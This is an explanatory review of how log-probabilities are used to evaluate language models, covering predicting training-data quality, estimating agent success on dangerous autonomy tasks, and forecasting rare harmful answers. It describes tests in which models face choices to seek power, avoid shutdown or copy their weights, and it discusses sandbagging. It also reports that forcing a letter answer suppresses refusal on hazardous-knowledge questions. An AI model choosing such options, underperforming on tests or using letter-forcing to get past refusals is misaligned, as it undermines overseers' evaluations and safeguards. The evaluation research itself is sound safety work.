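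When a model refuses to answer, its letter probabilities can also be better evidence of its knowledge than its written answers. Llama 2 7B refused to answer every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, so its written answers scored zero, but its letter probabilities still gave a score. If that score is clearly above chance, the model has knowledge that doesn't appear in its replies. Letter probabilities can therefore help find abilities that training has hidden, even though they are a poor guide to what users will read.

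All six models date from 2023 or early 2024, and disagreement fell sharply with size in the Llama 2 family, so the percentages probably don't apply to current models. Wang and colleagues also tested only the probabilities of the option letters, not of each option's full text.

### Which measures from small models work best

Before an expensive training run, developers often need to predict which of several collections of training text will produce the best model, but not how accurate that model will be. To compare the collections, they train a small model on each. If the small models are all guessing, their accuracy can't show which collection is better, but the probabilities they assign to the answers may.

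Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, built a large test of this. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters, on 25 collections of text. Then they took every pair of collections and checked whether the small models correctly predicted which one gave the billion-parameter model higher accuracy. Guessing would be right half the time. They compared several measures:

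- the probability of the correct option
- the total probability of all the listed options
- the correct option's share
- its margin over the strongest wrong option
- accuracy itself

For small models, the probability of the correct option and the total probability were at least as good as the other measures on most tasks, and clearly better on five of the ten main benchmarks. With 0.01% of the large model's training compute, likelihood measures correctly predicted more than 80% of comparisons on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag.

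The total works well even though it also rises when a model gives wrong answers a higher probability. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it reflects how much text on the subject the model was trained on, which fits the finding that the probabilities of right and wrong options rise together. A small model may learn what a biology answer looks like before it can pick out the right one, and that early learning helps to show which training text is better.

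The two raw probabilities tended to lose this advantage when the small models used more than about a tenth of the large model's compute. Accuracy, share and margin then predicted better, and the raw probabilities sometimes even became worse predictors than before. Models of this size can often tell the options apart, so the probabilities of the wrong options carry useful information. An evaluator who uses the same measure at every model size will therefore sometimes use the wrong one.

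The results on written answers were mixed. On two programming benchmarks, the small models' accuracy was almost useless for choosing between collections, while the probability they gave the correct solution identified the better collection about 80% of the time. On two mathematics benchmarks, the probability was no better than accuracy for making this choice. It did predict which collection would give the large model a higher probability of the correct solution in over 80% of comparisons, but that higher probability did not lead to more correct answers.

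*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) also found that small models' losses were highly correlated with large models' losses on HellaSwag and COPA, a test of cause and effect, even though the small models' accuracy was no better than chance. Because this correlation is between losses, it is weaker evidence about accuracy than the comparisons in *DataDecide*.

Likelihood works better at small sizes partly because it makes differences between models easier to distinguish from random variation. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Its noise is the relative variation in one model's score across the last few versions saved during training. The ratio of signal to noise accounted for about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often small models' scores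 ranked training collections correctly. Replacing accuracy with a likelihood measure that had a higher ratio made the rankings more reliable and reduced forecasting errors.

Scoring a supplied text provides other statistics besides likelihood. Patel and colleagues, who combined 80 such statistics to compare unrelated models, also tried them one at a time on the *DataDecide* collections. They took worked answers written by a larger model and measured how often the next token was among the small model's five most likely, giving common tokens more weight. This ranked more than 85% of pairs correctly with about 0.001% of the large model's compute. Rankings based on the small models' accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do equally well. They picked this statistic because it did best on these collections, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. They found no statistic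 that was best in every setting.

Ranking two collections correctly is much easier than predicting a score. The usual way to predict a score is to extrapolate the log-probability of the correct answer to the larger model, then convert it to accuracy with a curve fitted to smaller models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compared this two-step method with fitting accuracy directly to training compute. The two-step method often matched the models used for fitting more closely but consistently made worse predictions, because the conversion magnified errors in the extrapolated log-probability.

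There is also no standard curve to rely on. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data and found that task performance, after a suitable transformation, closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict accuracy instead of choosing a curve to fit. The network receives the probabilities of individual tokens, rather than their average, and the model's accuracy so far. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, 44% lower than the usual S-shaped curve's. Because the network also receives past accuracy, the result does not show how much of the improvement comes from the token probabilities, or how well the network would work while accuracy is still at chance.

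## Scoring a human-written solution to an agent task

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by running commands or browsing the web. The software prompts the model, carries out the action the model writes, adds the result to the prompt and repeats. A run can take dozens of steps, so evaluators usually can't do enough runs to see a rare success. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had this problem in 2024 when they tested Gemini models on dangerous tasks, including some that would help an AI system spread and acquire resources on its own.

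They used four methods, moving to the next only when the previous one gave no estimate:

1. Run the whole task repeatedly and count the successes.
2. Divide the task into milestones, run the agent from the start of each one, and multiply the success rates.
3. Sample several possible actions at every step, let a human expert choose one, and convert the amount of help into a probability.
4. Take a solution written by a human and calculate the probability that the model would write it.

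Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested the milestone and expert methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) and found that both tend to underestimate how often agents succeed.

### The probability of a written solution

The fourth method extends the string probability to a whole run. Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the tokens of the solution that the agent itself would have to write, including its notes to itself. Let $c_{<j}$ be everything else the model sees before token $j$, such as instructions and tool outputs. The estimate is

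$$P(\text{success}) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c_{<j})$$

Tool outputs appear only as conditions because the model doesn't write them. If the agent asks for a list of files, the computer supplies the list, so the list's tokens add no factors to the product.

If every tool always gives the same output for the same action, the product is the exact probability of that run, so it is a lower bound on the success probability. If tool outputs vary, the product can be higher than the run's true probability. Suppose a solution relies on a web page that appears in one search out of 1,000, and the model would almost certainly use the page correctly. The product might be 0.9, although the agent would succeed this way less than once in 1,000 runs.

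In practice, the product is much more likely to be far too low. If the solution has 300 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the product is about $10^{-29}$, yet the same agent might solve the task half the time by using other commands, working in a different order or wording its notes differently. If the tokens in the agent's own runs also typically have a probability of 0.8, a successful 300-token run that it has just produced is equally improbable, so the low product doesn't show that the human-written solution is unusual.

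The estimate also depends on details unrelated to the task's difficulty. Adding a 50-token comment to the code, again at a probability of 0.8 per token, would lower the estimate by a factor of 70,000. A human author who happened to write more like the model could raise the probability of each of the 300 tokens from 0.8 to 0.9, which would raise the estimate by 15 orders of magnitude.

For this reason, Højmark and his co-authors judged the method too unreliable for safety decisions. They did not test it, so they have no measurements of how unreliable it is on real tasks.

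### Milestones reduce noise but exclude other routes

The milestone method assumes that the agent must complete certain steps, called milestones, in a fixed order. The success probability is then the probability of completing the first milestone, times the probability of completing the second after the first, and so on.

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent completes each 5% of the time, so it completes the task once in 400 runs. If we do 100 full runs, the chance of seeing no success is 78%. About 95 of those runs fail at the first milestone and provide no information about the second. If we instead make 100 attempts at each milestone, the chance that the estimate is zero is only about 1%. When the researchers simulated this example ten million times, the estimate from full runs had 9.5 times the variance of the milestone estimate.

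Højmark and colleagues treated the two methods as requiring equal compute, because each milestone is only part of the task. An evaluator who could stop a full run as soon as it failed the first milestone could do nearly twice as many full runs with the same compute, which would reduce the advantage of milestones to about a factor of five. They also prove that milestones never increase the variance if each milestone gets as many attempts as there are full runs. Their proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the result also holds with the exact formula.

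To test the estimates' accuracy, the researchers chose ten tasks with two to eight milestones each. Several came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and involved running code, analysing a spreadsheet or solving logic puzzles. GPT-4o attempted most of the tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo the rest. For each task, the researchers made 100 full runs and 100 attempts per milestone. Each attempt at a milestone after the first started from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone.

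The milestone estimates were good when a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The measured success rate was outside the 97.5% interval on one task out of ten. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate was above the interval on seven tasks. Two of these misses were by less than two percentage points and could be chance, because the measured rates also came from only 100 runs. But others were large. On a puzzle hunt through a series of folders, the top of the interval was 48%, and the agent succeeded 79% of the time.

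The estimates were too low because agents found routes that the milestones excluded. In one problem, the researchers expected a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model used marathons per hour. Agents sometimes guessed the output of a long program without running it. In a DeepMind task about building a web product, the agent was supposed to sign up for a recipe service before installing some software, though either order would work. Setting up a Bitcoin wallet suits the method better, because it is hard to create a wallet before downloading the software, or to generate an address before creating the wallet.

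The estimate also depends on where each milestone starts. On the hardest task, modifying a script twice, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven had produced poor code. The overall estimate was 0.1% when the second milestone started from these attempts and 4.3% when it started from a human-written solution. The agent got the final answer right in 3% of full runs.

### Converting expert help into a probability

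In the third method, expert best-of-N, the model proposes $N$ completions at each step. The evaluator sorts them from most to least probable, and an expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. Choosing the completion in position $i$ costs $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits, and each bit halves the estimated success probability. If the expert chooses positions $i_1, \dots, i_k$ over $k$ steps, the estimate is

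$$P(\text{success}) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}$$

A step therefore contributes a factor of 1/2 if the expert takes the first completion, 1/6 if they take the second and 1/12 if they take the third. These factors add up to 1 over all positions, but they don't measure how often the model makes progress. The evaluator calculates the probability of every completion, but the method uses these probabilities only to sort the list.

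Because no step can contribute more than 1/2, even a trivial step at least halves the estimated success rate. One task was to submit the number 1, then keep doubling it and submitting the result. GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded in 96% of runs, but expert best-of-N gave an estimate of 0.4%. Eight steps at 1/2 each would give this figure, so the expert probably accepted the first completion at every step.

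No other formula for converting bits into a success rate would solve this problem. If an evaluator adds ten trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", the bit count rises by at least ten while the success rate hardly changes. With enough such steps, the easy task will have the same bit count as a hard one.

Højmark and colleagues explain the error by comparing expert best-of-N to importance sampling, which estimates the probability of a rare event by drawing from a distribution that produces it more often. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each draw $x$ by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is its probability under the original distribution and $q$ its probability under the new one. At a step where almost any completion would do, the expert changes little, so the weight should be close to 1, but expert best-of-N uses at most 1/2.

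The same researchers proposed an alternative, the Expert Completion Ratio. At each step, the expert counts how many sampled completions make progress, then continues from the best one. If 8 of 10 make progress at one step and 5 of 10 at the next, the estimate is about 40%. The table compares the methods on six of the ten tasks. The last column gives the share of 100 full runs that ended with the right answer.

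| Task | Milestones | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a script twice | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Debug a program | 36% | 5% | 30% | 40% |
| Write a series of scripts | 67% | 14% | 65% | 76% |
| Hunt through folders | 39% | 0.4% | 37% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 56% | 0.2% | 24% | 91% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 95% | 0.4% | 98% | 96% |

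Expert best-of-N gave a higher estimate for the script-modification task, which has a 3% success rate, than for three tasks with success rates of 79% or more, so its estimates can't even be used to rank tasks by difficulty. The Expert Completion Ratio did much better, but each of its estimates is an average over only three expert-guided runs, and the freon result is still badly wrong. The method assumes that a completion the expert rejects can never lead to success, which becomes less plausible as agents get better at correcting their mistakes. Continuing from the best completion can also cause the opposite error, by making later steps easier than in an ordinary run.

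### Comparing models on the same solution

The probability of a written solution can still be useful for comparing models, because an awkward comment or unusual file name usually makes the solution less likely under all of them. However, such comparisons worked poorly for the unrelated models that Patel and colleagues ranked.

In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) got much better results when predicting which base models would make good programming agents after further training. They used successful runs by strong agents, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, instead of human-written solutions. They replayed each run, reran the task's software tests after every code change, and treated the first change that made the tests pass as the decisive step.

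They then measured the probability that each base model assigned to the action at the decisive step, in bits per byte. Across ten base models, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.964 with success rates after training on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Averaging over all steps gave a correlation of 0.915. With ten models, a few changing places accounts for this difference, so it is weak evidence that the decisive step is the best one to score. Both correlations are far above the −0.394 that Yu and colleagues found for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems used in earlier forecasts.

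A weakness of likelihood is that two versions of a program can differ by one character and have almost the same probability, even though only one passes the tests. Yu and colleagues therefore also started each base model just before the decisive step, sampled 16 continuations and accepted any that passed, so the result didn't depend on one exact text. This gave a correlation of 0.988, equivalent to one pair of neighbouring models swapping places in the ranking. However, the strong agent has already explored the code and done much of the work by that point, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the base model would complete the whole task.

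Some developers already use likelihood this way. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes tracking a model during training by measuring its bits per byte on agent runs that were not in its training data.

The test format can also cause a low success rate. Agent software relies on instructions that base models have not learned to follow, and Yu and colleagues report that these models almost never complete SWE-bench tasks in the standard setup. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), Qin, Huang and colleagues changed the format to resemble a log that the model could continue. They supplied the first few steps of another agent's run, after checking that these did not reveal the solution, and gave one hint if the model got stuck repeating an action or submitted nothing. Six base models then solved between 7% and 38% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on a single try with one version of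 the agent software. For models like these, fixing the format is more informative than estimating a tiny probability of success.

Qin and colleagues also compared saved versions of a model they were training. Its success rate rose from 10% to 27% during the stage of training that introduced agent runs and longer texts. Because they had full runs, they could check whether the model had improved at exploring, editing or testing code, which the likelihood of someone else's solution can't show.

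### Locating the difficult step

The log-probability of a solution is a sum, so an evaluator can also break it down by action. Suppose a solution has five actions with probabilities of $10^{-3}$, $10^{-2}$, $10^{-14}$, $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$. Their product, $10^{-24}$, is useless as an estimate of success, but the third action deserves attention. It may require an idea the model doesn't have, or it may just contain a long and arbitrary file name. To find out, the evaluator can start the agent just before the third action and let it continue. If it succeeds in 30 runs out of 100, the low probability came mostly from the wording.

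Some tasks may have no single difficult step. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares an agent trained by reinforcement learning with the model it was trained from. On a set of command-line tasks, the trained agent's individual actions were still plausible under the original model, and its choices at single steps were not consistently better. The trained agent's advantage may come from many small differences that add up over a run.

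Milestones also help identify where an agent fails, even when they give poor estimates of overall success. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents on security tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash at first seemed bad at reusing what it needed to obtain earlier in the task, but checkpoints showed that it had usually failed to obtain it.

Comparing products across runs of different lengths is riskier. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes predicting failed runs by multiplying an agent's confidence at each step. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, substitutes that contained no information about confidence generally predicted failure at least as well as the real values. This is probably because longer runs have smaller products and also fail more often. A solution's probability also shrinks with length, so a low value may only mean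 that the solution is long.

### Newer estimators for rare success

A record with no successes at any milestone can still put an upper limit on the estimated risk from an agent, but the limit depends on what happens after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed one of the DeepMind tasks, which had four milestones. Two Gemini models had each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. If the four success probabilities are equal, each model's 40 failures are compatible, at 97.5% confidence, with a success probability of up to 8.8% per milestone, so the chance of passing all four in a row is at most 0.006%.

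An agent in the real world can try again after it fails. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it can make 185 attempts at individual milestones before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, that limit falls to 10 attempts. The same 40 failures could therefore be reassuring for a task where one mistake ends the operation but give almost no reassurance when the agent can save its work.

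These limits assume that no route avoids the milestones and that the agent does no better in deployment than it did from the prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test does not check either assumption. The ten-task experiment suggests that the first is often false.

Weighted ensemble sampling, which Højmark and his co-authors had recommended trying, doesn't need fixed milestones. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapted it from physics simulations. The program generates many partial replies in parallel, each with an equal share of the total probability. At intervals, it groups them by how promising they look, copies those in sparse groups and drops some in crowded ones. It then divides each group's probability equally among the replies that remain in it.

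For example, suppose one partial reply out of 100 looks promising and has a weight of 0.01. The program makes 50 copies of it, each with a weight of 0.0002, and continues them separately. If two of the copies succeed and nothing else does, the estimated success probability is 0.0004. With ordinary sampling, the promising reply would probably have failed and the estimate would have been zero.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the program groups the replies. Poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but, unlike a badly chosen milestone, does not exclude any route to success. They tested the method on harmful text in single replies, using the model's internal activations as one way to judge which replies looked promising. To use it on agents, an evaluator would also have to copy the agent's environment, including its files and running programs, every time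 the method copies a partial run.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses log-probabilities more directly. Its method alters a copy of the model so that the copy produces the rare event more often, samples from the copy, and weights each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Expert best-of-N lacks this correction. For events with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, such as the appearance of particular tokens, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the training of the copy. The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead edits a text repeatedly to move it towards the event. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it never found events with a probability below about $10^{-5}$.

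Yang and colleagues developed their method with agents in mind but tested it only on text from two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The method will be harder to use on longer runs because each sample's weight is a product over its tokens. If the original model gives each token in a sample just 1.1 times the probability that the copy does, a 300-token sample has a weight of about $3 \times 10^{12}$ and would far outweigh all the others.

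## Forecasting rare harmful answers from small test sets

A developer might test a model on a thousand harmful prompts before release and find that it refuses them all. After release, the model may receive billions of prompts, and a few may get a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Anthropic, proposed a way to forecast such failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Their method measures how close each test prompt came to getting a harmful answer and extrapolates from the closest ones, whereas other estimators search for the rare prompts directly.

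The elicitation probability $p$ is the probability that a given prompt produces a specified behaviour in one sampled reply. A single refusal looks the same whether $p$ is $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-12}$, but $10^{-3}$ is a much stronger warning because a slightly better prompt of the same kind might produce the behaviour often.

### Three ways to measure a prompt

Calculating the elicitation probability exactly would require judging every possible reply, so Jones and colleagues used approximations. For each dangerous substance in their tests, they wrote a one-sentence answer that reveals a key fact and picked the most informative word in it.

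One way to approximate the probability that a model reveals a fact is to compute the probability it assigns to a specific sentence stating that fact. This takes a single pass through the model per prompt, but the estimate is usually far too low because the model could reveal the same fact in many other words.

The keyword's probability, given the prompt and the part of the sentence before the keyword, takes just as little compute to calculate. It can't be lower than the string probability, which multiplies it by the probabilities of the other tokens. However, it is calculated as if the reply had already begun to comply, so it usually overestimates the risk from someone who can only send a prompt. It is a suitable estimate for an attacker who can write the beginning of the reply and let the model continue, which is called prefilling.

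The share of sampled replies that contain the keyword anywhere comes closest to the actual risk, because it allows for any wording. It also takes by far the most compute, since 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts means generating a million replies, compared with 10,000 passes for either of the other measures. With 100 replies per prompt, it can't distinguish between probabilities far below 1%. It can also overestimate or underestimate the risk, because it counts a refusal that names the ingredient in a safety warning as harmful but misses useful instructions that avoid the word.

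### Extrapolating from the ten highest scores

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest elicitation probability is an estimate of $Q(1{,}000)$ and the tenth highest is an estimate of $Q(100)$. To estimate $Q(n)$ for larger $n$, the Gumbel-tail method converts each elicitation probability into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

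It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of $n$, and extends the line to the size of the deployment.

Two invented points are enough to show the calculation. Suppose that the 1-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the 1-in-1,000 prompt has $10^{-4}$:

| One prompt in | Elicitation probability | $-\ln p$ | Score $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
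| 100 | 0.000001 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 |

The score rises by 0.41 with each tenfold increase in $n$, so $-\ln p$ shrinks by a third each time. The forecast for the 1-in-100,000 prompt is 0.017, so an attacker who found it and kept repeating it would succeed about once in 60 tries. Taking the logarithm twice keeps the forecast between 0 and 1. A straight line through the ordinary log-probabilities would reach a probability of 1 at 100,000 prompts and 100 at a million.

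The method gets its name from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many draws follows one of three distributions, including the Gumbel. If the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above a score falls almost linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel by arguing that drawing more prompts is a little like training for longer, and training loss tends to fall as a power law. This analogy is loose, so the method should be judged by how well it forecasts.

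One unusual prompt in the test set can greatly change the forecast. If the 1-in-1,000 prompt in the example had a probability of $10^{-3}$, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.18; at $10^{-5}$, it would be 0.0003. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

Measuring only one sentence also distorts the forecast, and the distortion is hard to correct afterwards. Suppose all harmful wordings together are 1,000 times as likely as the chosen sentence for both test prompts, so the elicitation probabilities are 0.001 and 0.1. The same calculation then gives 0.77 for the 1-in-100,000 prompt. Multiplying the original forecast of 0.017 by 1,000 would give 17, which is not a probability.

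The fitted line can be used to forecast three things:

- **The most dangerous prompt.** The forecast for the highest elicitation probability among $n$ prompts is $Q(n)$.
- **The share of prompts above a threshold.** In the example, the line reaches a probability of 0.5 at about one prompt in 2.4 billion.
- **The chance of at least one harmful answer.** If users send each of $n$ prompts once, this is $1-\prod_i (1-p_i)$. It can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous, because small probabilities add up.

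### Results on dangerous substances

Jones and colleagues tested the method on ten chemical and nine biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out the information. After discarding prompts that already contained the keyword, the researchers measured elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

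They forecast from sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared each forecast with what happened on a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000. (For the chance of at least one harmful answer, they simulated up to 500,000 by drawing prompts repeatedly.) As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the small set, so that typical prompts shaped the forecast as much as extreme ones. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude:

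| Forecast | Measure | Gumbel-tail method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Whole sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | Keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | Whole sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest elicitation probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. This advantage is important because an underestimate gives a developer false reassurance. For deployments of 10,000 prompts, increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the average error from 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

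The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer would have no obvious way to tell whether a given forecast was close or badly wrong.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether an automated attacker should generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

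### The check by repeated sampling

Most of these tests used the probability of one sentence or word. To test whether the method also works for harmful answers in any wording, Jones and colleagues sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. They drew 100 replies per prompt, or 500 for substances where few prompts had succeeded at all. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 10,000 prompts. They left out substances for which a prompt in a small pilot had already succeeded at least half the time.

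The forecasts had an average absolute error of 0.17 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 1.5) according to the main text, and 0.12 according to the appendix. Assuming that the worst deployment prompt would be no worse than the worst test prompt gave an error of 0.47.

These errors look much smaller than those for whole sentences, but the task was easier. The deployment sets were smaller, and a share measured from 100 replies is either zero or at least 0.01, which makes errors of several orders of magnitude less likely. The check still supports the idea that the highest elicitation probabilities rise predictably when any wording counts.

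In some cases, no test prompt succeeded more than half the time but a deployment prompt did. The forecasts predicted 75% of these cases. That figure doesn't count false alarms, which a developer deciding whether to delay a release would also want to know about.

### Misaligned choices

Another set of tests involved no attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) for assistants in fields such as medicine and sales. Jones and colleagues combined these with 107 two-option questions. The misaligned option in each was to gain power, avoid being shut down, or copy the model's weights or other important information elsewhere. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply so that the next token had to be an option letter, and used the probability of the misaligned option's letter as the elicitation probability.

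Forecasts of the highest probability across system prompts had an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The gap was narrower when no test prompt made the misaligned option the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most useful. In those cases, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, respectively. When the researchers combined the probabilities from ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well.

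Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect behaviour in open-ended conversations. Their caution is well founded, since Wang and colleagues found that the answer letter with the highest probability often differs from the option the model chooses in its written response. An agent's actions may differ even more.

### Later tests of the forecasts

Angell and colleagues criticise using a handwritten sentence as a proxy for harm, and instead estimate the probability that an automatic judge would classify a reply as harmful. They use importance sampling, drawing replies from a version of the model that they made more compliant by adding a vector to its internal activations. Their estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the method requires access to the model's weights.

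These estimates depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from about $10^{-7}$ to 0.28. Estimates as low as $10^{-7}$ are hard to verify, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful replies much sooner. A test set with only one version of each request could therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

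Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This test was much easier than Jones and colleagues' test, because the deployment set was only a little over twice the size of the evaluation set and a random split puts rewrites of the same request in both.

The forecasts were less accurate on real user prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and forecast the highest such probability at deployment from 44 prompts at a time. They tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model,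 the actual highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast.

A test set of 44 prompts is less than half the size of the smallest one Jones and colleagues used, so these factors may overstate the error in a normal evaluation. But Schwarzer and Niekum also explain why the method can fail, by dividing the error into parts with different causes.

Part of the error is noise. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a roughly 1-in-1,000 event, but a score that high may occur only once in 5,000 prompts. On average, such errors make the fitted line too steep and the forecast too high. Even if the true scores follow a straight line, a forecast for 100 times as many prompts is typically as high as it should be for 460 times as many. This may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. A different rule for placing the points removes the average bias but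 leaves the noise.

The true curve may also bend beyond the test set. If scores rise faster than a straight line, the forecast will be too low, and if they level off, it will be too high.

The most worrying error comes from kinds of prompt that the test set doesn't contain. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works on the model. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. A line fitted to such a test describes only the ordinary prompts, and fitting it more carefully won't help.

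Some forecasts were also too high. Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts from a broader WildChat set to forecast five other scores, including the length and toxicity of replies, for 50,000 prompts. The average forecast was too high for four of the five. They suggest that some scores have an upper limit, which the line runs past, but their checks did not settle whether this explains the errors. For a score based on the probability of harmful tokens, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. An evaluator therefore can't fix the method by adding a standard safety margin.

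Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. In a game where users try to extract a password, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. Their first attempts on toxic prompts also produced much better forecasts, but the models they checked had stopped giving usable replies and wrote mostly asterisks. A gentler version reduced the error by a factor of about three, and the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The failed runs show why researchers need to check an accurate forecast of one score against what the model writes.

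### Refusal, ignorance and deliberate underperformance

A model may have a low elicitation probability because it doesn't know the answer, because it knows the answer and refuses to give it, or because it is deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Whether the model is ignorant or refusing doesn't affect a forecast of what users will receive from a given set of prompts, but it matters for judging what the model can do, since an attacker may get past a refusal with a better prompt or remove it with further training. Sandbagging makes the forecast unreliable, because a model that behaves differently when tested gives misleading scores.

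Log-probabilities can help to separate refusal from ignorance, because an evaluator can see where in the answer the probability is lost. Suppose two models both give a harmful sentence a probability of $10^{-10}$:

| | Opening words | Keyword | Remaining words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $10^{-9}$ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Model B | $10^{-3}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.2 |

Model A almost never starts to comply, but when it does, it is likely to give the right fact. Model B starts far more often but probably lacks the fact. Jones and colleagues did not use their keyword measure to make this distinction. An evaluator who did would need to score some wrong keywords in the same position, in case the right one is easy to guess. A low keyword probability also wouldn't show that a model lacks the fact, since a model can begin to comply and then refuse.

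Multiple-choice questions provide more direct evidence. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question eight or ten times in open-ended form to measure how often the model refused, then added four answer options and read the most likely next token. With the options, the models almost never refused, and they were about as accurate on questions they usually refused in open-ended form as on questions they never refused. The letter probabilities therefore revealed knowledge that the models would not state when asked openly.

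Epifantsev and colleagues also looked at how this happens inside the models. With open-ended questions, the probability of a refusing first word rose gradually from layer to layer. With multiple-choice questions, the models settled on a letter within a few middle layers, and the refusal never developed. Disabling ten components that promote the answer letters in Llama lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised that of a refusing first word from under 0.01 to about 0.05. This suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing, though most of the effect remained.

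The same result is a reason to be cautious about the tests on misaligned choices. If forcing a model to answer with a letter suppresses refusal, it may also suppress whatever would stop the model from taking a harmful action in a real conversation.

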